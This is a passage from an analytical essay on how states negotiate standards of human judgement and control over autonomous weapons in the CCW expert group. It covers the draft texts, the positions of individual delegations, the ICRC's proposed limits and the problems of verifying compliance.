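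More information doesn't always help. An operator who reads that a target is 87% likely to be legitimate still has to decide whether that is enough. If the figure is accurate, about 13 of every 100 such attacks would hit the wrong target, but the operator can't tell from it what those 13 targets are. A plausible explanation can also persuade people to accept a mistake. Puscas adds that a simple display may only hide a system's complexity.

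Training could correct some of what went wrong with the Patriot by teaching crews where the system tends to fail. But even well-chosen, well-trained supervisors make more errors the longer they watch, and a system that keeps learning in the field may no longer behave as it did when they practised with it.

Research on cars shows that drivers are especially at risk between partly and highly automated driving, because they may think the car is handling more than it is. A crew whose weapon switches between modes could make the same mistake, so the conditions for handing over a task matter as much as the display.

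Puscas's report draws on published research and interviews with eight experts, and many of its examples come from cars and older automation. It is good evidence that design and training affect performance. It doesn't compare crews using autonomous weapons with and without a particular interface, so it can't show how much control an army would regain or whether the gain would last in combat.

Bode and Watts agree that training is necessary but say it is not enough. For each targeting decision, they argue, operators must understand how the system works and where it is weak, understand the situation, and be able to question the machine's choice. They want the law to forbid the weapon where operators can't meet these conditions. Their standard is stricter than SIPRI and the ICRC's approach and, like Sharkey's conditions, would probably rule out Goalkeeper's automatic fire even over an empty sea.

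Bode's most practical proposal is to state what each person in the system is there to do, such as catch errors, stop the system in an emergency, slow it down, protect human dignity or answer for the result. What a person needs depends on the job. Someone who has to stop a malfunctioning weapon needs a working switch and enough time to use it. Catching a wrong target requires information that didn't come from the software that selected it, and a commander who won't punish the person for rejecting it.

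## Can a standard that depends on context bind governments?

No treaty specifically requires armies to give the people who supervise autonomous weapons enough time, information and freedom to reject a target. In the Geneva talks on whether to write one, governments have long assumed that the right human role depends on the circumstances. The main objection is that each government could decide for itself what the circumstances require and certify that it had complied.

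### How context entered the talks

In 2019, the CCW's member states endorsed 11 guiding principles from their expert group, the GGE. Under one of them, human–machine interaction may take various forms and happen at various stages of a weapon's life cycle, as long as the weapon's use complies with the law. Under the same principle, states should consider the operational context and the characteristics of the weapon as a whole when deciding what kind of interaction is needed and how much. "Interaction" was easier to agree on than "control" because "interaction" is a broader term that includes merely switching a weapon on.

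A 2022 policy paper from the British Ministry of Defence called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This could mean real-time supervision or limits that people set beforehand. The GGE's 2023 report was more specific about limits, concluding that states should restrict the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations, and should train operators adequately, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

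The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, introduced a "rolling text" in 2024, a draft he revised as the talks went on. By 2025 it included "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the United States objected that this was a new term and not a requirement of IHL. It also argued that states understood such terms differently, and that combining judgement and control in a single standard left even more room for interpretation. It wanted the group to spell out what existing law requires and which measures help meet those requirements.

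The American objection had merit, because two governments can both endorse "context-appropriate" control while one requires a live video link and the other requires only a timer. Acheson (2026) reported in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that in December 2025 the chair moved the phrase from the draft's part on existing law to its part on rules specific to autonomous weapons. This partly met the objection but also made the phrase easier to drop.

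### What the December 2025 draft asked for

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) states that context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed to ensure that a weapon's use and effects comply with international law. The draft lists five measures to achieve this, followed by duties that apply before deployment and throughout the weapon's life. It doesn't assign them to levels of command, but most fit naturally at a particular level.

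| Measure | Who would mainly carry it out |
|---|---|
| A human assesses the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command and with due regard for ethics | Operational and tactical commanders, with their legal advisers |
| People limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, so that they can anticipate and control the effects | Operational staff set the outer limits, and tactical commanders tighten them for each mission |
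| The weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, even by learning during the mission | Officials at the political and strategic levels buy a weapon with this safeguard, and commanders authorise any changes |
| People can deactivate the weapon in time, "and/or" it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself | Engineers and officials provide the mechanism, and tactical operators use it |
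| The weapon stays within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects | Operational and tactical commanders |
| Lawyers review the weapon, and forces test it, train its users and work against bias in the data and automation bias | Ministries and the top military command |

Under another clause, states should ensure context-appropriate human judgement and control "across the lifecycle" of the weapon. This fits Ekelhof's finding that many people control an attack at different stages. But the clause doesn't specify how much control is needed while the weapon is in use, so a government could offer careful testing and planning in place of supervision, as the Dutch did with their "wider loop".

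The draft also leaves open which human makes the legal assessment. The assessment covers the effects of identifying, selecting and attacking targets, which suggests that someone should make it for the particular attack. But a government that reads the draft less strictly could argue that the lawyer who approved that type of weapon two years earlier had already made it.

Most of the measures are recommendations. The draft uses "prohibited" and "must" mainly where existing law applies, and "should" for the measures on human control. Acheson reported that some observers wanted legal reviews, testing and training to be obligations. Others worried about the word "significantly", which would allow a weapon to make smaller changes to its own mission, though no one has defined what counts as small.

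### Did "context-appropriate" survive?

The chair circulated a draft report in July 2026, suggested new wording during the final session and issued a revised draft on 3 September. The group adopted its report by consensus the next day. According to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), 128 states agreed to it.

The phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" appears to have disappeared. According to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair described a requirement of "control and human judgment", without "context-appropriate", when he presented the adopted report to other diplomats the following week. Türkiye's delegate used the same words just before the adoption.

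The statements of the chair, the ICRC and several delegations reveal other changes since December.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | By September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Name for the human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Context | Part of the name | A separate paragraph in the chair's suggestions, on factors such as the operational context and the weapon's characteristics |
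| Making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL | States "shall refrain" from it | The chair removed the paragraph on 3 September |
| Restriction to military objects | Included | Gone from the July draft |
| Limit on the number of attacks | Included | Left out of the chair's suggestions, though several delegations asked him to restore it |
| Changes to mission parameters | No "significant" change without a human | The chair preferred "material" to such terms |
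| Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable weapons | Not required in those terms | Added by July, then reworded |

Seeking consensus can remove provisions from a text, as happened with the paragraph on manufacture. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) transcript, the chair explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it implied a treaty, while the weaker "should" risked diluting obligations that states already had. He therefore removed the paragraph and left the matter to possible future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted this but accepted the revised draft as a basis for agreement.

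At least one more paragraph seems to have disappeared from the draft on the last day. The revised draft apparently covered changes to mission parameters in paragraph 37(d), but Türkiye cited the same rule as 36(d) the next evening. The missing paragraph may be the one on context, which delegates could have deleted or merged with the paragraph before it. Austria later complained of deleted paragraphs and of "partly fundamental" changes that a few delegations had requested at the last minute.

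### Why the order of the words mattered

Changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement" means that "human" describes only judgement. In the debate transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Pakistan's delegate warned that the new order could suggest that a machine might control itself. He argued that it is people who set the target type, limit the area and keep the ability to deactivate the weapon. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) likewise urged states to attach "human" to both words.

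Israel wanted the change because it thought the old phrase "strongly invites" people to read it as a demand for continuous control. Its delegate argued that people can also exercise judgement through a weapon's design, its operating limits and the decision to activate it. The United Kingdom also supported the new order because it sees human mechanisms as one part of a wider set of controls that keep an operation lawful.

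Norway reluctantly accepted the new word order, as long as the rest of the text preserved the substance. The chair suggested a sentence saying that human beings exercise control "directly or indirectly", which would make the order less important. The dispute then moved to the rest of that sentence, which said that people must determine that an attack's anticipated effects will comply with the law.

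Pakistan objected that this condition could let a judgement replace control. A commander who decided in good faith before launch that an attack would be lawful could meet the requirement even if nobody could restrain the weapon afterwards. Pakistan's delegate distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, the ability to act. For example, a commander may study a ferry timetable carefully but still be unable to stop a weapon when a ferry arrives early.

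Norway added that a judgement before launch is sometimes but not always enough, because IHL requires constant care to spare civilians and people have to reassess an attack when circumstances change. It supported an Irish proposal that people stay able to act on their judgements while the weapon operates. Singapore replied that this would be impossible for air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds. Norway answered that the proposal doesn't require constant control, only that when the law requires someone to make a judgement, that person can apply it to the weapon at that moment.

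Norway's reading would allow Goalkeeper to fire automatically at a supersonic missile, since the crew makes its judgements before switching on the automatic mode. A weapon that circles near a ferry route for hours would be harder to justify, because the law would probably require new judgements during the flight.

### A set of requirements or a menu?

States disagreed even more about the list of measures. Israel regarded them as practical tools that may help in particular circumstances, and proposed saying that measures "can include, where appropriate" the listed items. Canada also denied that they were existing or cumulative obligations. The ICRC called them a minimum baseline for every autonomous weapon, with only the details varying. It pointed out that the list already leaves states a lot of freedom, because it sets no maximum area or duration.

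Bangladesh warned that phrases such as "can limit" and "taking into account" risked making essential safeguards optional. Pakistan preferred mandatory wording but was willing to accept wording that made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. Norway praised the chair's version for doing that. Such wording helps diplomats reach consensus by postponing their disagreement.

Israel also proposed changing the draft's rule on mission parameters, which forbade certain changes unless a human had carried out or authorised them. It wanted to forbid only changes that would violate IHL, because a lawful update might happen automatically within limits that people had set in advance. Compliance would then depend on a legal judgement that the state would normally make itself. Under the draft rule, an investigator could use the weapon's logs to establish whether a person had authorised a change.

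Two states put their readings on record around the time of the adoption:

- **Russia** agrees that human control is important for complying with IHL, but says states should choose its specific forms and methods. Its delegate saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions, and argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm.
- **Türkiye** joined the consensus on the understanding that references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control at every phase, according to a United Nations transcript. It reads the word "must" as referring only to the obligations that each state already has. It also said that the rule on mission parameters allows a weapon to act autonomously within limits that a person has authorised.

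Few governments in the debate wanted constant direct control, and Norway and the ICRC explicitly said that the law doesn't always require it. Many supporters of human control also agree that its form may vary. Russia's claim goes further, because if each state also decides whether its chosen form is sufficient, no other state can say that it has fallen short.

### What the Review Conference decided

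The CCW's member states held their five-yearly Review Conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign coalition, had counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, 66 of them parties to the CCW. The coalition, Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026).

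The conference ended early on 21 November with a weaker result. Anews reported that the expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. A majority of states favoured a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed it. Some delegations also rejected the word "negotiate", so the conference agreed on "develop", according to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS.

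Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, pointing out that in a UN General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had supported a call to negotiate. The CCW decides by consensus, so a single state can block a decision despite that majority.

How strict an instrument's rules are does not depend on whether it is binding. A binding protocol that required only "appropriate" measures might change very little, while a political declaration that named forbidden targets could influence which weapons armies buy, even though no court could enforce it. The new mandate leaves open whether an instrument would be binding and how strict its rules would be.

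### Would the December draft have ruled anything out?

One way to test the objection is to apply the draft to the Harpy, a weapon that many people consider under-controlled. Suppose a government launches one to search a wide area for enemy radars for nine hours. A legal adviser has approved the mission, the target type is narrow, and the weapon has a boundary, a time limit and a single warhead. It can't rewrite its own instructions, and it destroys itself if it finds nothing. The government could claim to have followed all five measures, even though nobody would look at the radar's surroundings before the attack.

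Critics could cite another clause, which prohibits using a weapon if people cannot anticipate and limit its effects as IHL requires in the circumstances. It is hard to predict who will be near a radar over a nine-hour period. But the government would say that it had assessed this risk and found it acceptable, and the draft sets no numerical limit and names no outside body to settle the dispute.

The draft would still have excluded weapons that significantly change their own list of targets, weapons with no boundary, and weapons that can neither be deactivated by a person nor deactivate themselves. If a future protocol made these measures mandatory, governments could break them in ways that others would recognise. The objection is strongest where the draft relies on imprecise words, as in "adequately" anticipated effects and "timely" deactivation. The measures also set no minimum time for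 an operator to decide. If Bode is right that everyday practice sets the standard where written rules don't, armies' existing practices will fill these gaps.

### The law already depends on context

Defenders of a flexible standard can point out that much of IHL has always depended on context and still binds governments. No treaty specifies how many civilian deaths are excessive for a given military advantage, or how many minutes a commander must spend checking a target. Canada, France and Japan all said that people must judge the human role case by case.

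Rules that depend on context bind people because someone else can review their decisions. Many countries require drivers to adapt their speed to the road and weather. A driver can't escape a fine by saying that 90 km/h felt appropriate in fog, because a court will ask what a reasonable driver would have done. Courts apply a similar test to attacks. According to the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines*, the appeals judges in the case of Radovan Karadžić, the wartime leader of the Bosnian Serbs, asked what the attacker could reasonably have believed about the specific object, given the information available.

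Such a test would be harder to apply to human control. Judges can draw on long experience of how commanders identify targets, but there is little shared practice on how long a weapon may search or how much an operator must know about its software. International courts also try few cases, usually long after the attack. The comparison with IHL therefore shows that a flexible standard can bind governments, but only if outsiders can review how they apply it. Russia's position would leave that review to each state.

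### Does "human control" add anything to existing law?

Israel argued in September that existing law is sufficient and that human control is only a possible means of complying with other rules, not a rule in its own right. Russia and the United States have also said that existing law is enough, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. On this view, a duty of human control is unnecessary if it repeats IHL, and states haven't agreed to it if it goes further.

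*Target Selection by Machines*, from the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, shows how demanding existing law may be. It argues that the duty to verify targets concerns the particular person or object under attack. The Danish military manual, for example, extends verification to anything that could help establish what the person or object is. The Pentagon's manual requires confirmation that the object of an attack is the intended target. If a person has selected the target, people can complete the whole duty before they launch the weapon.

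If a weapon chooses from a class of targets, people can verify before launch that a radar signal belongs to an enemy air-defence system, but they can't verify that the particular radar it will attack is away from a hospital. If the duty to verify targets applies to each object, a government that considers existing law sufficient still has to explain how it verifies targets that nobody has seen. In that case, the phrase "human control" might add little, but only because the law already requires much of what supporters of the phrase want.

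The duty to verify also requires attackers to do only what is feasible, which depends on their equipment. An army that buys loitering weapons without cameras or data links could later say that checking the target's surroundings wasn't feasible. Its commanders would still have to choose suitable weapons, but only from those the ministry had bought. A rule that people must be able to apply their judgement to the weapon, as Norway and Pakistan wanted, could address this limit because it would apply when engineers design a weapon and officials buy it.

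### Fixed minimums beneath a flexible rule

States could also combine the two approaches by setting some limits that apply everywhere and requiring further limits where the situation calls for them. Traffic law does this by setting a maximum speed and requiring drivers to slow down in fog.

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed two such limits in August. The first would ban autonomous weapons that target people, including any that people trigger by being present, coming near or touching them. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon wouldn't risk attacking civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces, armed groups or criminals would obtain these weapons.

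The second would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use, purpose or location. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then returns to ordinary service. Someone who described the bus as a target in the morning could be wrong by the afternoon, while a tank would still be a military objective.

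Applied to the weapons discussed earlier, these limits would give clear answers in several cases:

- A ground robot that selects people as targets would be illegal everywhere, however carefully a commander had limited its mission.
- The software in the Zaporizhzhia strike could not lawfully have chosen the propane tanks, because they aren't military by nature.
- Goalkeeper could still fire at missiles, and apparently also at military aircraft with crews, because an aircraft is an object.
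- Harpy could still search for radars, and neither limit would settle whether nine hours is too long.

The ICRC's limits are therefore weaker in one respect than Amoroso and Tamburrini's proposal, which would require a person to approve attacks on crewed vehicles, partly because the crews may surrender. The ICRC's limits probably don't go that far because armies already use autonomous weapons against ships and vehicles, and few would give them up.

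Fixed limits can also do harm. A ban on targeting people would rule out an automatic gun that guards an empty minefield, even if a human guard would be more likely to shoot the wrong person. Rules that apply everywhere always have some bad results like this, but they don't require anyone to trust a government's account of the context.

The CCW has already combined fixed numbers with a flexible duty. Its protocol on mines, amended in 1996, requires all feasible precautions to protect civilians, taking into account the circumstances at the time. It also requires that, of the anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery, no more than 10% fail to destroy themselves within 30 days and no more than 1 in 1,000 still work after 120 days. Anti-personnel mines must also be as detectable as 8 grams of iron. The United States and Russia have joined this protocol, so they have accepted numerical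 limits on a weapon before.

A similar annex for autonomous weapons could set a maximum failure rate for self-deactivation. A maximum search time would be harder to set, since half an hour may be too long over a town and unnecessarily short over an empty sea. States could set different limits for different surroundings, as Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest, or require a new human authorisation after a fixed number of attacks. Norway supported a limit on the number of attacks partly for this reason, and such a limit is one of the few proposed measures that an army could apply without interpreting a vague term.

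### What could an outsider verify?

A fixed limit also requires a way to discover when a government breaks it. As Anews pointed out after the Review Conference, public information doesn't always establish how far people were involved in a particular attack. Outsiders can learn more about what a weapon can do than about how its users controlled it.

| Question | What an outsider might find | What only the user's records would show |
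|---|---|---|
| Can the weapon select targets by itself? | Advertising, public trials, captured weapons | Which mode it was in during an attack |
| How long and how far can it search? | Its endurance and range | The limits for that mission |
| Can it destroy or deactivate itself? | Wreckage and unexploded weapons | How often the mechanism failed in tests |
| What does it treat as a target? | The pattern of what it hits over many attacks | The target description in its software |
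| Did a person judge the attack? | Witnesses, leaks and interviews | Who decided, when, and with what information |

Even the first question can be hard to answer, because manufacturers have given conflicting accounts of weapons such as Harpy and the Kargu-2, and new software can make a remotely controlled drone autonomous without changing its appearance.

Physical evidence from a single attack may not show whether a person or a machine chose the target. Suppose investigators establish that a jammer was blocking all radio control when a drone hit a moving lorry. Software probably guided the drone at the end, but an operator may have selected the lorry before losing the signal.

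The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would also be hard to verify. A program that recognises lorries could be retrained to recognise people, and an inspector who looked only at the drone wouldn't notice. The ban would still help, because companies could no longer openly sell such weapons in countries that accepted it, and engineers and soldiers who knew about one would know it was illegal.

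Governments have so far offered outsiders little access. The December draft encouraged states to exchange information about their legal reviews voluntarily, but allowed them to keep information secret for security or commercial reasons. It required states to investigate possible violations effectively, but through their own internal mechanisms. In September, the chair reduced what appears to be the same clause to its essentials so that it wouldn't interfere in states' internal matters. Türkiye said that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data.

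To check most of the December measures, investigators would need a record of the target types, area and duration a commander set, the information available at launch, any changes during the mission, and when people made decisions. They wouldn't always need the source code. The record would show, for example, whether an operator had ten minutes or ten seconds to decide. The requirement that weapons be traceable, which delegates added by July, could support a duty to keep these records, depending on its final wording.

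Armies will object that the records would reveal how they fight. They could keep the records secret at first and give them to a court or a trusted investigator later, much as Dutch forces report each use of a weapon to the public prosecutor. An army could also deposit a digital fingerprint of each record with an outside body on the day of the attack. The fingerprint wouldn't reveal the contents, but it would no longer match the record if someone altered it. This wouldn't stop an army from recording false information or refusing to hand over the record. Still, it would be easier to prove that a record is missing than that control was lacking, so the expert group could agree on a duty to keep records before it agrees on how much control is enough.
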